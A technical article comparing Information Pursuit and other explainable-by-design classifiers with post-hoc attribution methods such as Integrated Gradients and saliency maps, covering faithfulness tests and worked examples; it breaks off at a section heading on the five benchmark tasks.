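# Comparing explainable-by-design classifiers with post-hoc explanations on vision and language benchmarks

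## Two kinds of explanation and what a comparison can measure

A classifier is a computer program that assigns an input, such as a photograph or a news headline, to one of a fixed set of labels. Deep neural networks are usually the most accurate classifiers for images and text, but they are called black boxes because a user cannot tell why a network chose one label over another by inspecting the very large number of parameters it learned from labelled examples. Research on explaining classifiers takes two main approaches. A post-hoc explanation uses a separate method to explain the predictions of a trained model without changing it, typically by scoring how much each pixel or word contributed. A by-design model is structured so that its prediction depends only on the image parts, concepts or answers shown in its explanation.

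Post-hoc methods are convenient because they work on an existing model and don't reduce its accuracy. Supporters of by-design models reply that a post-hoc explanation can misdescribe the model. In *Interpretable by Design*, Chattopadhyay, Slocum and colleagues (2022) compared the two approaches directly. They built a question-based classifier using Information Pursuit, which always selects the question expected to reveal the most about the label given the answers so far, and claimed its "superiority over post-hoc explanations" on image and text tasks. The strength of such a claim depends on what the experiment measured and which model each explanation described.

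### One bird, two explanations

One of their examples is a photograph of a Great Crested Flycatcher from the Caltech-UCSD Birds dataset, which covers 200 species and lists 312 yes-or-no attributes such as beak shape and wing colour. After five questions the classifier had recorded a perching shape, an all-purpose beak and a yellow belly, but no yellow throat or upperparts. Four species fitted those answers. The answer to the sixth question, about a black breast, ruled out the Green Jay and Scott's Oriole. The answer to the seventh, about the colour of the back, separated the flycatcher from the greyish-backed Tropical Kingbird. After nine questions the probability of the correct species was 99 percent. The explanation consists of these nine questions and their answers, called a query-answer chain.

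Suppose an ordinary deep network labels the same photograph correctly and someone runs an attribution method on it. The output is an attribution map, also called a saliency map or heat map, which is an image of the same size with a score at every pixel. The scores might be high on the belly and head and low on the sky, but the viewer has to infer why. The belly could score high because the network responds to yellow, to feather texture, or to the outline of the body. The map also doesn't show how the network distinguished the flycatcher from the kingbird, whose belly is yellow too.

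A convolutional network, itself a black box, answers each question in the chain, such as "is the belly yellow?". Because the individual annotations were noisy, Chattopadhyay and colleagues gave all training photographs of a species the same attributes by majority vote. If most photographs of a species were labelled as having black wings, all of them were. Their guarantee of faithfulness therefore covers the step from answers to species, but not the step from pixels to answers.

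The concept bottleneck model (CBM), which Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020, is the method most similar to the question-based classifier. A first network $g$ maps the input $x$ to a list of named concepts, $\hat c = g(x)$, and a second function $f$ maps the concepts alone to the label, $\hat y = f(\hat c)$. A user can therefore correct a wrong concept by hand and watch the label change. A CBM uses its whole list of concepts for every input, whereas Information Pursuit picks a short list for each one. If $f$ is linear, its weights show how much each concept counts, but Chattopadhyay and colleagues object that linearity is often unrealistic and that a more flexible $f$ is a black box again. A subtler weakness is that when $g$ passes on probabilities instead of yes-or-no values, the probabilities can carry information that the concept names do not describe.

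### How attribution methods divide a prediction

Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan published in 2017, starts from a baseline $\bar x$, an input that stands for the absence of information. For images this is usually a black picture. Let $F(x)$ be the model's score for a label. The attribution to feature $i$ is

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i-\bar x_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\bigl(\bar x+\alpha(x-\bar x)\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha .$$

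The method averages the sensitivity of $F$ to feature $i$ along a straight line from the baseline $\bar x$ to the input $x$, then multiplies that average by the feature's change from its baseline value. The attributions add up to $F(x)-F(\bar x)$. A pixel that already equals its baseline value receives exactly zero, regardless of how the network's output depends on it.

Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a payoff among players. The features take the place of the players, and $v(S)$ is the model's output when only the features in the set $S$ are present. With $n$ features in the full set $N$,

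$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl(v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr).$$

This is the average change that feature $i$ makes when features are added one at a time, taken over all possible orders. The exact sum runs over every subset of the other features, which is infeasible even for a small image. A handwritten digit of 28 by 28 pixels has $2^{784}$ subsets of pixels.

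DeepSHAP, from Lundberg and Lee's 2017 paper *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, avoids the sum by using the structure of the network. It compares the activations for the input with those for a background example. At each simple operation, it divides the change in output among the operation's inputs, then multiplies these shares backwards through the layers to the pixels. It averages the results over a set of background examples. The method is fast because it solves many small problems instead of one very large one. It is approximate because multiplying the shares from each part of a network does not generally give the Shapley values of the whole network.

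Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value agree for $F(x_1,x_2)=x_1x_2$ at the input $(1,1)$ with baseline $(0,0)$. On the line between these points both coordinates equal $\alpha$, so the derivative with respect to $x_1$ is $\alpha$, and Integrated Gradients assigns $x_1$ the value $\int_0^1\alpha\,d\alpha=1/2$. The Shapley value averages over the two orders in which the coordinates can change from 0 to 1. Changing $x_1$ first leaves the output at 0 and changing it second raises the output to 1, so the average is also $1/2$. By symmetry, $x_2$ receives the same. The methods differ for $x_1x_2^2$ at the same points, where Integrated Gradients assigns $1/3$ to $x_1$ and $2/3$ to $x_2$, while the Shapley values remain $1/2$ each.

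The attributions of $1/2$ each also omit how the inputs interact. The function $(x_1+x_2)/2$ receives the same attributions at the same input, but setting one input to zero lowers the average to $1/2$ and the product to 0. The scores don't show that the product is nonzero only when both inputs are. With inputs restricted to 0 and 1, a chain of questions would show this dependence, because it would check $x_1$ first and then check $x_2$ only if $x_1$ was 1.

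### Accuracy, faithfulness, length and usefulness

Accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model labels correctly. A post-hoc method cannot change it, because it explains a model that is already trained. A by-design model can be less accurate than a black box, since its query set or concept list may omit information that the black box would use.

Faithfulness is how far an explanation reflects what the model used. For a deep network, there is no known true account to compare against, so researchers usually alter the input and measure how the output changes. If the pixels an explanation scores highly matter to the model, removing them should lower the model's confidence in its prediction more than removing other pixels. Tests of sufficiency and comprehensiveness on text use the same idea. Guo, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *DeepFaith*, wrote ten such metrics in a common notation and noted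 that they often rank explanations differently.

One of the ten, faithfulness correlation, removes every possible subset of features and correlates the summed attribution scores of the removed features with the drop in output. The product function above is a useful check because the model is fully known. Removing nothing lowers the output by 0, and removing $x_1$, $x_2$ or both lowers it by 1. The corresponding summed scores are 0, 1/2, 1/2 and 1. The Pearson correlation between the two lists is about 0.82, and no other pair of scores does better. It falls short of 1 because one number per feature cannot fully represent an interaction. A moderate faithfulness score may therefore be due as much to the format of the explanation as to any error in the method.

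The length of an explanation depends on the unit used to measure it. On handwritten digits, Chattopadhyay and colleagues needed 21.1 questions on average when each question revealed a single pixel, and 4.6 when each revealed a 4 by 4 patch. The shorter chains of questions revealed more of the image, 54.7 pixels on average. An attribution map scores every pixel, so it has no natural length, and an experimenter comparing it with a chain has to choose where to cut it off.

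An explanation is useful if it helps someone predict what the model will do, notice a mistake, or decide whether to accept a label. Only an experiment with human participants can measure this, and the result need not agree with the other three measures. For example, a chain of two hundred answers may be perfectly faithful and still be of little help to a reader in a hurry. People can also find an unfaithful map very persuasive.

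### Different explanations usually describe different models

Most comparisons change both the type of explanation and the model being explained. The attribution map explains a black box, while the query-answer chain explains another model, which has its own accuracy and its own way of using the input. Suppose that the black box recognises flycatchers largely by the branches on which people photograph them. A faithful map would highlight the branch, while the question-based classifier, whose questions cover only the bird, would report the belly and the back. If the experimenter then tests how well a third model can name the species from the selected evidence, it may well do better with the belly than with the branch, and the map would score lower because it describes its own model correctly. Conversely, an unfaithful map may score well because it highlights the middle of the picture, where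 the bird happens to be.

Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, distinguish reliability, which is how well a model $h$ approximates the phenomenon $f$, from faithfulness, which is how well an explanation $g$ approximates $h$. They argue that even perfect scores on both would not show that the phenomenon works as the model does, because neither check takes the structure of the phenomenon as an input. They are concerned with scientific discovery, but the distinction also applies to benchmarks. A test that predicts true labels from selected evidence measures reliability and faithfulness together. A by-design model makes $g$ part of $h$, which removes the error between them but leaves the link between $h$ and $f$ as uncertain as before.

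A cleaner experiment would use the same model for both explanations. One could run Integrated Gradients on the by-design model, where the evidence used is known, and measure how much of that evidence the attribution map recovers. Otherwise, a comparison should at least report how a random or central selection of the same size performs, so that readers can see how much of the score is due to the explanation.

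### The case against attribution maps

Doubts about whether saliency maps reflect the model they explain go back to *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues reasoned that a network's parameters hold everything it has learned, so a map that hardly changes when random numbers replace the parameters cannot explain what the network learned. They randomised Inception v3, an image classifier trained on ImageNet photographs, in 17 steps from the output layer to the input, and compared the map at each step with the original. They did the same with smaller networks for handwritten digits and clothing. In a second test, they trained the small networks on shuffled labels until they had memorised more than 95 percent of the false labels. A map of such a network should differ from a map of a properly trained one.

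The plain gradient, which rates each pixel by the derivative of the label's score, changed substantially in both tests. So did Grad-CAM, a coarser map computed from the last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation did not change under parameter randomisation. It differs from the plain gradient only by discarding negative values on the way back through the network, which makes its maps look cleaner. Adebayo and colleagues compared these maps to the output of an edge detector, a classical image filter that uses no model.

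Integrated Gradients fell in between. In maps of a junco, a small songbird, the shape of the bird stayed visible after several blocks of the network had been randomized. This happens because the method multiplies the gradient by the input, so the outline survives even when the gradient is noise. When Adebayo and colleagues ignored the signs of the scores, the maps from before and after randomization also ranked the pixels similarly, but when they kept the signs, the rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. Sundararajan and Taly, two of the method's inventors, replied in the same year that signed maps pass the test. Their reply is fair, because both sides were describing the same results and the sign carries meaning in Integrated Gradients. The warning still stands that a person looking at a map may see the object's shape even when parts of the network are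 random.

Yang and Kim introduced a different kind of test in 2019. They pasted objects into photographs of scenes and trained one network to identify the object and another to identify the scene. The object is irrelevant to the scene label, so a map that marks it as important to the second network is suspect. Chattopadhyay and colleagues summarise the outcome as frequent false positives, meaning high scores for features irrelevant to the prediction. But a network may respond to an object that is useless for its task, so comparing the two networks' maps gives better evidence than either map alone.

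Chattopadhyay and colleagues cite both studies as grounds for preferring by-design models, but the 2018 evidence against the two post-hoc methods they tested is weaker than their citation suggests. The result for Integrated Gradients depends on whether the maps keep the sign of the attributions, and Adebayo and colleagues did not examine DeepSHAP. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) ran parameter randomisation on a version of DeepSHAP in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, and the maps did change.

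### Objections to the randomisation tests

The tests soon drew criticism themselves. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, a workshop paper, argued that the choice of task had distorted the 2018 results. In a picture of a handwritten digit, the digit is the only thing there. A random network may produce a map of the digit, and the digit is also the correct map for a trained network. The similarity of the two maps then proves nothing about the method. In causal terms, the task $T$ influences both the trained model and the images on which one tests it. Yona and Greenfeld therefore average over tasks:

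$$\Lambda(x)=\sum_t \bigl(S(x;M_t)-S(x;M')\bigr)\Pr(T=t\mid X=x),$$

where $S$ is the map, $M_t$ the model trained on task $t$, and $M'$ the random model. A method fails only if this difference is near zero.

They then designed tasks in which the correct map is known and differs from what an untrained network would highlight. In one, the network had to detect whether the bottom half of a digit was missing. In another, a digit shared the image with a rectangle or a circle, and separate networks learned to name the digit or the added shape. A third paired small ImageNet photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, with only one of the two determining the label. Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both passed on these tasks, and in the examples shown, guided backpropagation highlighted the right object. These results refute the idea that guided backpropagation ignores the model everywhere,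 but they don't make it safe on ordinary photographs, where most people would use it and where the 2018 insensitivity remains. Yona and Greenfeld accept that a map independent of the model is useless for debugging, but they worry that a careful version of the test may be too weak to separate one method from another.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations*, attacked the measurement. The tests often compare two maps $A$ and $B$ by structural similarity (SSIM), which for each patch of the image multiplies a term for the means by

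$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB}+C_2}{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2+C_2},$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance of the maps, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and $C_2$ is a small constant. Pure noise has zero covariance with any other map, so this term nearly vanishes and the noise counts as highly responsive to randomisation. Gradients in deep networks behave much like noise. Part of their good showing in 2018 may come from that.

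Binder and colleagues also showed that randomising a network's upper layers does not fully randomise its output. Many networks contain skip connections, which copy activations past a layer unchanged. In ResNet-34, which has such connections, the class scores before and after randomising a layer remained clearly correlated, so a faithful map should remain similar too. Even without skip connections, strong activations in the lower layers tend to dominate the output under random weights. Their theorem shows that if one of two equal-sized groups of activations is at least ten times stronger than the other, the weaker group has at most about a 3 percent chance of contributing more.

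Their experiment on 1,000 ImageNet images then reversed the ranking. They replaced the 30 highest-scoring regions of each image with blurred copies and recorded how far the prediction fell. Guided backpropagation and several variants of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes shares of the output score backwards through the network, clearly beat the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients. Binder and colleagues concede that blurred patches make odd images, and several of them had invented LRP, which the randomisation test ranks low. Their argument about noise does not depend on either point. They keep the test as a pass-or-fail check but reject it as a way to rank methods. In the abstract of the 2023 conference version, they warn more mildly that the test "can be overinterpreted".

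*Sanity Checks Revisited* (Hedström et al., 2023) and *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber et al., 2024) proposed two modified tests. One averages over samples to reduce the influence of noise. The other drops the similarity measure and records how much more complex the map becomes once the whole network is random. Both papers report more reliable results, but two of the researchers also co-wrote the Binder critique, so this work is not an independent assessment of it. The original test is still used. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to the maps of HiT, an image classifier built for patch-level interpretability, and found that they changed greatly under randomisation. Under Binder and colleagues' interpretation, passing the test shows that the maps depend on the network's parameters, but cannot show that they are more faithful than another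 method's maps.

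## How Information Pursuit classifies by asking questions

Randomisation tests check whether an attribution map depends on the network it explains. Information Pursuit (IP) makes this check unnecessary for the final prediction step, which uses only the answers listed in the explanation. Donald Geman and Bruno Jedynak introduced the method in 1996 as "active testing", to track roads in satellite images. In 2022, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, including Geman, used it to build a general classifier.

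### The query set

A user first defines the query set $Q$, a fixed list of questions that have a clear meaning and that a program can answer from the input. For birds, $Q$ holds the 312 yes-or-no attributes. For news headlines, it holds 1,000 questions about whether a particular word occurs. For handwritten digits, each query names one of 676 positions for a 3 by 3 window, and the answer is the nine black or white pixels in that window, which can form 512 patterns.

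The answers have to contain enough information to settle the label. Write $X$ for the input and $Y$ for the label. A query set is sufficient if, for every input $x$ and label $y$,

$$p(y\mid x)=p\bigl(y\mid \{x' : q(x')=q(x)\ \text{for all } q\in Q\}\bigr).$$

Information Pursuit requires the answers to all its queries to predict the label as well as the whole input does. Two inputs with identical answers must therefore have identical label probabilities. Queries about whether a word is present easily break this condition. "Dog bites man" and "man bites dog" give the same answers, although an editor might file them in different sections.

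The theory assumes sufficiency, meaning that the answers to all the questions predict the label as well as the full input does, but the experiments only approximate this. Chattopadhyay and colleagues report that on all five datasets, the best black box given the full input was more accurate than a classifier given all the answers. They attribute the gap partly to the loss of word order in the headlines and of shades of grey in the clothing images.

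### Short chains and the greedy rule

A strategy $\pi$ is a rule that takes the history of queries and answers so far and returns either the next query or a signal to stop. The history is empty at the start, so every input gets the same first query. Inputs with the same history also get the same next step, so a complete chain of queries and answers can't be the start of a longer one. Otherwise, the same evidence could be a full explanation for one image and an unfinished one for another.

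Among all strategies, Chattopadhyay and colleagues want the one with the shortest average chain that still predicts almost as well as the full input:

$$\min_\pi\ \mathbb{E}\bigl[\,|\mathrm{expl}_\pi(X)|\,\bigr]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\bigl[d\bigl(p(Y\mid X),\,p(Y\mid \mathrm{expl}_\pi(X))\bigr)\bigr]\le\epsilon .$$

Here $\mathrm{expl}_\pi(X)$ is the chain for input $X$, $d$ measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and $\epsilon$ is the error the user will tolerate.

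Nobody can solve this problem exactly at a realistic size. Laurent Hyafil and Ronald Rivest proved in 1976 that constructing an optimal binary decision tree is NP-complete, which means that no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time. With 312 yes-or-no queries, there are 312 choices for the first query, $311^2$ for the two second queries (one for each answer to the first), and $310^4$ for the four third queries, which gives more than $10^{17}$ strategies for chains of only three questions.

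IP avoids the search by choosing one query at a time. It always takes the query with the highest mutual information with the label, given the history:

$$q_{k+1}=\arg\max_{q\in Q}\ I\bigl(q(X);Y\mid S_k\bigr),\qquad I\bigl(q(X);Y\mid S_k\bigr)=H(Y\mid S_k)-H\bigl(Y\mid q(X),S_k\bigr).$$

$S_k$ stands for the first $k$ answers. $H$ is the entropy, $-\sum_y p(y)\log_2 p(y)$, which measures uncertainty in bits; a fair coin flip has one bit of entropy. The mutual information between a query's answer and the label is how much the answer reduces uncertainty about the label on average.

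If $d$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how poorly one distribution approximates another, the original problem's accuracy constraint requires the information gained at each step to add up to at least $I(X;Y)-\epsilon$. IP chooses the query that maximises the next term in that sum, and does not account for which later queries that choice will make useful.

When the chain ends after $L$ queries, the classifier returns the most probable label given the answers:

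$$\hat y=\arg\max_y\ p(y\mid S_L).$$

### Four species and three questions

Suppose a bird belongs to one of four equally likely species, A to D, so the initial uncertainty is 2 bits. The query set has three questions. The table gives the probability of a "yes" for each species and the information each query provides before and after query 1.

| Query | A | B | C | D | At the start | After "yes" to query 1 | After "no" to query 1 |
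|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Is the belly yellow? | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 bit | 0 | 0 |
| 2. Is the throat black? | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.81 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| 3. Is the crest raised? | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.53 bit | 0.53 bit | 0.53 bit |

Query 1 always leaves two species, which reduces the uncertainty from 2 bits to 1, a gain of 1 bit. Query 2 identifies the species if the answer is "yes", which happens a quarter of the time. Otherwise three species remain, with $\log_2 3\approx1.58$ bits of uncertainty. The average remaining uncertainty is therefore $0.75\times1.58\approx1.19$ bits, and the gain is $2-1.19=0.81$ bits. Query 3 also divides the species evenly, but one photograph in ten shows the crest in the unusual position. This noise reduces the gain by 0.47 bits, from 1 bit to 0.53.

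IP therefore starts with the belly question. If the answer is "yes", only A and B remain, and the throat question now provides one full bit of information because its answer determines the label. If the answer is "no", the throat question provides no information, since neither C nor D has a black throat. IP then uses the crest question instead, and its answer gives either C or D a probability of 90 percent.

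Every chain here has two queries. A strategy that began with the throat would reach the same conclusions but need an average of 2.25 queries (one for A, two for B and three for C or D). The example also shows an insufficient query set. If the photograph makes clear whether the bird is C or D, the remaining 10 percent of doubt comes from the limits of the questions.

### When to stop

Chattopadhyay and colleagues use two stopping rules. The information rule ends the chain after $L$ queries if no remaining query is worth more than a small amount:

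$$\max_{q\in Q} I\bigl(q(X);Y\mid S_m\bigr)\le\epsilon\quad\text{for } m=L,\dots,L+T .$$

The confidence rule ends it when one label is probable enough:

$$\max_y p(y\mid S_m)\ge 1-\epsilon\quad\text{for } m=L,\dots,L+T .$$

The confidence rule suits tasks in which the input determines the label, and the 2022 experiments used it for digits with a threshold of 99 percent. It works badly on ambiguous inputs such as species C or D above, where the probability never passes 90 percent, so the classifier would ask every query without reaching that threshold. The information rule stops once there is nothing left to learn, whatever the final probability. The researchers used it for birds, with $\epsilon=0.007$, and for headlines, with $\epsilon=0.001$.

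The waiting period $T$ guards against stopping too early. Suppose a label is 1 when exactly one of two fair coins shows heads, and each query reveals one coin. Neither coin alone carries information about the label, but once one is known, the other gives one full bit of information about it. Without a waiting period, the information rule would stop before the first query.

Waiting creates a small problem for the explanation because, as written, the decision to stop after $L$ queries depends on the answers to $T$ further queries that the reported chain leaves out. For the clothing pictures and the handwritten Japanese characters of KMNIST, the appendix describes a safer version that stops only after the classifier's confidence has been at least 99 percent for five queries in a row. If the chain includes those five queries, the explanation again contains everything the classifier used.

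### Estimating information with a generative model

The table of four species gave all the probabilities, but for real images they have to be estimated. An ordinary decision tree estimates them by counting the training examples that match the history, and it soon runs out of examples. The bird dataset has 11,788 photographs, so fourteen questions that each halve the remaining set would leave less than one. Chattopadhyay and colleagues instead train a generative model, which learns how probable each combination of answers is and can assign probabilities to histories that never occurred in training. They also compute only the branch that the current input follows, so they never have to store the full tree.

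Earlier versions of IP simplified the estimate by assuming that the answers are independent once the label is known, but this is often false. If two species are equally likely and the answer to a query is "yes" for 80 percent of photographs of one and 20 percent of the other, a "yes" raises the probability of the first species to 80 percent. A second "yes", from an exact copy of the query under another name, should leave that probability unchanged, but a model that assumes independence counts the evidence twice and arrives at 94 percent. It also estimates that the copy adds 0.18 bits of information when it adds none, so its chains contain redundant questions and its confidence is too high. Real queries are rarely exact copies, but their answers can still be dependent because the lighting and pose of a photograph affect many of them at once.

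The 2022 version accounts for these shared influences with a hidden variable $Z$, a short list of numbers that describes how examples of the same label differ. It assumes that the answers are independent only when both the label and $Z$ are known:

$$p\bigl(Q(x),z,y\bigr)=p(y)\,p(z)\prod_{q\in Q}p\bigl(q(x)\mid z,y\bigr).$$

A variational autoencoder (VAE), which consists of two neural networks trained together, learns this model. The encoder turns a set of answers and a label into a distribution over $z$, and the decoder turns $z$ and the label back into a probability for each answer. Overlapping image patches share pixels, so they are dependent even when $z$ is known. For those, the researchers trained the VAE on single pixels and multiplied the probabilities of the pixels in a patch, leaving out any pixel that an earlier query had revealed.

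To find the first query, IP draws many values of $z$ from a standard normal distribution, runs the decoder on them and averages the results. That gives the joint probability of each answer and label, and from it the mutual information. Later steps need values of $z$ that fit the answers already recorded. IP obtains them with the unadjusted Langevin algorithm, which repeats the update

$$z^{(i+1)}=z^{(i)}+\eta\,\nabla U\bigl(z^{(i)}\bigr)+\sqrt{2\eta}\;\zeta^{(i+1)} .$$

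Up to a constant, $U(z)$ is the log-probability of $z$ together with the recorded answers for a given label, $\eta$ is a step size and $\zeta$ is random noise. The gradient moves $z$ towards values that explain the history, and the noise keeps it exploring all such values instead of settling on the best one. The samples follow the correct distribution only approximately. Each new answer then updates the label probabilities by Bayes' rule,

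$$p(y\mid S_k)\ \propto\ p\bigl(q_k(x)\mid y,S_{k-1}\bigr)\,p(y\mid S_{k-1}),$$

and the cycle starts again. The hidden variable adds no secret evidence about the input, because at test time IP infers $z$ from the reported answers alone and averages it out.

In an image of a handwritten 6, the first patch was near the centre and contained part of a vertical stroke, so most of the probability went to the digit 1. A patch about three pixels lower contained a horizontal stroke, and the probability shifted to 2, 3, 6 and 8. After two more patches, the probability of 6 was above 90 percent.

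This sampling is slow. The researchers drew 12,000 samples at every step for images and birds, and 10,000 for headlines. On the digits, one query took about 47 seconds, so the whole test set of 10,000 images, at an average of 5.2 queries each, takes about four weeks.

### V-IP: learning which question to ask

A generative model computes far more than IP needs, since all that matters at each step is which query comes next. Chattopadhyay, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Variational Information Pursuit for Interpretable Predictions*, therefore trained a network to choose the query directly. Their method, V-IP, uses two functions. The querier $g$ takes a history $S$ and returns a query, and the classifier $f$ takes the history with the new answer added and returns label probabilities. Training them together means solving

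$$\min_{f,g}\ \mathbb{E}_{X,S}\Bigl[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(P(Y\mid X)\,\|\,\hat P(Y\mid q(X),S)\bigr)\Bigr],\qquad q=g(S),\quad \hat P=f\bigl(\{q,q(X)\}\cup S\bigr).$$

The querier and classifier score well if the prediction after one more answer is as close as possible to the prediction from the full input. In practice, this objective amounts to the usual cross-entropy loss on the true labels, so training doesn't require knowing $P(Y\mid X)$.

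The best possible querier turns out to follow the IP rule. For a fixed history $s$, the loss splits into two parts:

$$I\bigl(X;Y\mid q(X),s\bigr)\;+\;\mathbb{E}\Bigl[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(P(Y\mid q(X),s)\,\|\,\hat P(Y\mid q(X),s)\bigr)\Bigr].$$

The KL term is the classifier's own error, and it falls to zero when $f$ returns the correct probabilities. What remains is the information about the label that the input still holds after the new answer. Since the answer is itself computed from the input,

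$$I(X;Y\mid s)=I\bigl(q(X);Y\mid s\bigr)+I\bigl(X;Y\mid q(X),s\bigr).$$

The left side doesn't depend on the query, so minimising the remaining information is the same as maximising the information the query gains. In the four-species example, if the photograph determines the species, the loss at the start would be 1 bit for the belly, 1.19 for the throat and 1.47 for the crest, which is the same ranking that IP gives.

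This proof covers ideal functions and requires that every history IP could encounter has a positive probability of appearing in training. The researchers first train on random histories. To make one, they draw an image, a number $k$ and $k$ random queries, and mask the remaining answers with zeros. The querier scores all the queries, and the classifier receives the answer to the highest-scoring one. Picking the highest score has no useful gradient, so training uses the gradient of a smooth approximation instead. But 312 queries have about $10^{94}$ subsets, most of which would never arise from sensible questioning, so the researchers later build the histories with the current querier. The networks then train on the kind of history they will encounter in use. This improved the trade-off between accuracy and chain length on most datasets.

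On the same server, V-IP took 0.11 seconds per query on the digits, about 400 times faster than the sampling version. Chattopadhyay and colleagues expected the generative version to keep an advantage when training data are scarce and its assumptions hold. Like IP, V-IP selects each query without accounting for later ones, because its loss rewards only what the next answer contributes.

V-IP can stop after a fixed number of queries, when the confidence rule is met, or under a stability rule, when the entropy of the label has fallen by no more than $\epsilon$ for several steps in a row. On average, the fall in entropy equals the mutual information, but a single surprising answer can raise the entropy. If an unexpected answer lowers the probability of one species from 90 to 50 percent, the entropy rises from 0.47 to 1 bit. Taken literally, the stability rule counts that step as stable because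 the entropy did not fall by more than $\epsilon$. Requiring several such steps in a row makes a premature stop less likely.

### How close the greedy rule comes to the best strategy

In one special case, Chattopadhyay and colleagues prove that IP is almost optimal. Suppose that the input determines the label and that $Q$ contains every yes-or-no question about the label, such as "is it A or C?". Then the average number of queries $L_{\mathrm{IP}}$ satisfies

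$$H(Y)\le L_{\mathrm{IP}}\le H(Y)+1 .$$

When IP can ask any yes/no question about the label, the most informative question is the one that comes closest to splitting the remaining probability in half, so only improbable labels need many questions. No strategy can average fewer than $H(Y)$ questions, where $H(Y)$ is the entropy of the label, and IP averages at most one more than the best strategy. For example, if four species A, B, C and D had probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, IP would ask "is it A?", then "is it B?", then "is it C?", stopping at the first yes. It would need 1.75 questions on average, which equals the entropy.

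No practical query set meets the condition. There are about $8\times10^{59}$ ways to divide 200 bird species into two groups, and 312 attributes cover almost none of them. Noisy answers also break the guarantee, which requires the label to determine every answer. The crest question above does not meet that requirement. Even the ideal query set would give useless explanations, because most of its questions would be whether the bird belongs to an arbitrary list of species, and "is it a Great Crested Flycatcher?" explains nothing when that is the label.

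The chains are much longer than the bound. For 200 equally likely species, the entropy is 7.6 bits, so the ideal query set would need at most 8.6 questions on average, but the attribute queries needed 14.7. Ten news topics have an entropy of at most 3.3 bits, but the word queries needed 199.3 on average, since most of the 1,000 words are absent from any one headline. It is unclear how much of the extra length comes from the greedy rule and how much from the queries, because nobody knows the best strategy for either query set.

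The greedy rule can exceed the best strategy by more than one question. This happens if the two-coin example also includes ten weak queries, each of which independently points to the correct label 60 percent of the time. A weak query provides 0.03 bits of information at the start and always provides some, whereas each coin alone provides none, so IP selects all ten weak queries first. Even if they all agree, the probability of the favored label reaches only 98.3 percent. With a threshold of 99 percent, IP therefore goes on to both coins and uses twelve queries, while the best strategy uses two.

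Chattopadhyay and colleagues describe guarantees for general query sets as an open problem. Related work gives a weaker guarantee when answers are noise-free. *Learning to search efficiently for causally near-optimal treatments* (2020) restates a 1999 theorem by Kosaraju and colleagues, which says that some greedy policy can identify one of $n$ hypotheses with at most order $\log n$ times as many tests as the best policy needs. The constant is unspecified, so the theorem gives no usable number for 200 birds, and it doesn't cover the noisy queries in the coin example. *Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations* (2010) still names greedy information gain among the most popular heuristics for choosing tests. *Performance Bounds for Active Binary Testing with Information Maximization* (2024), by Chattopadhyay, Haeffele and colleagues, returns to the problem and calls finding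 the best strategy virtually impossible in most real applications.

### What "faithful by construction" covers

IP explanations are said to be faithful by construction because the label probabilities depend only on the answers in the chain. In V-IP, the classifier receives zeros in place of every answer the querier didn't request. Two photographs that produce the same chain therefore get the same label, apart from sampling noise in the 2022 version. No attribution method can guarantee this for an ordinary deep network.

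For word and patch queries, the property extends almost to the raw input. A program checks whether a word occurs or copies nine pixels, and a reader can verify either by eye. But for bird attributes, the convolutional network that supplies the answers takes the whole photograph as input, so its "yes" to "is the belly yellow?" may depend on the belly, the head or the branch.

The training data make this plausible. Since all photographs of a species share the same majority-vote attributes, a flycatcher whose belly is behind a leaf is still labelled as having a yellow belly. The network can reduce its error by recognising the species from what is visible and giving that species' attributes. The chain would then present an answer as evidence for the species when the network had inferred that answer from the species. Covering the belly in test photographs and checking whether the answer changes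 would help detect this. When Branson and colleagues applied the same greedy rule to these birds in 2014, a human user answered the questions, which avoids the problem but requires a person for every image.

Chattopadhyay and colleagues fitted their VAE to the network's answers instead of the human annotations, so that it could account for the network's errors. This is sensible for accuracy, but it changes what an answer means. If the network regularly predicts a yellow belly for a species with a white one, the VAE learns to treat "yellow" as evidence for that species. The label can then be correct and the chain of answers faithful to the computation, even though the answer about the belly is false. V-IP has the same problem, because its answers about birds also come from a trained network.

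Even the step from answers to label is only partly open to inspection. A user can see which answers were used and how the probabilities changed after each one, but in both versions a neural network turns the answers into probabilities. The researchers' objection to concept bottleneck models with a flexible final stage therefore also applies to the V-IP classifier, although its list of inputs is shorter.

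The guarantee also depends on the queries having the meaning the user gives them. Chattopadhyay and colleagues suggest that where people can't easily write questions, each query could report the activity of a neuron that seems to detect a concept. Someone would then have to establish after training what the neuron detects, which brings the uncertainty of a post-hoc explanation into the queries themselves.

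## Accuracy of question-based classifiers on digits, clothing, birds and news

A classifier that uses only the answers to a fixed list of questions discards part of its input, and it discards more if it stops before using all the answers. In 2022, Chattopadhyay and colleagues measured how much this reduces accuracy on three sets of small images, a set of bird photographs and a set of news headlines.

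### The five tasks

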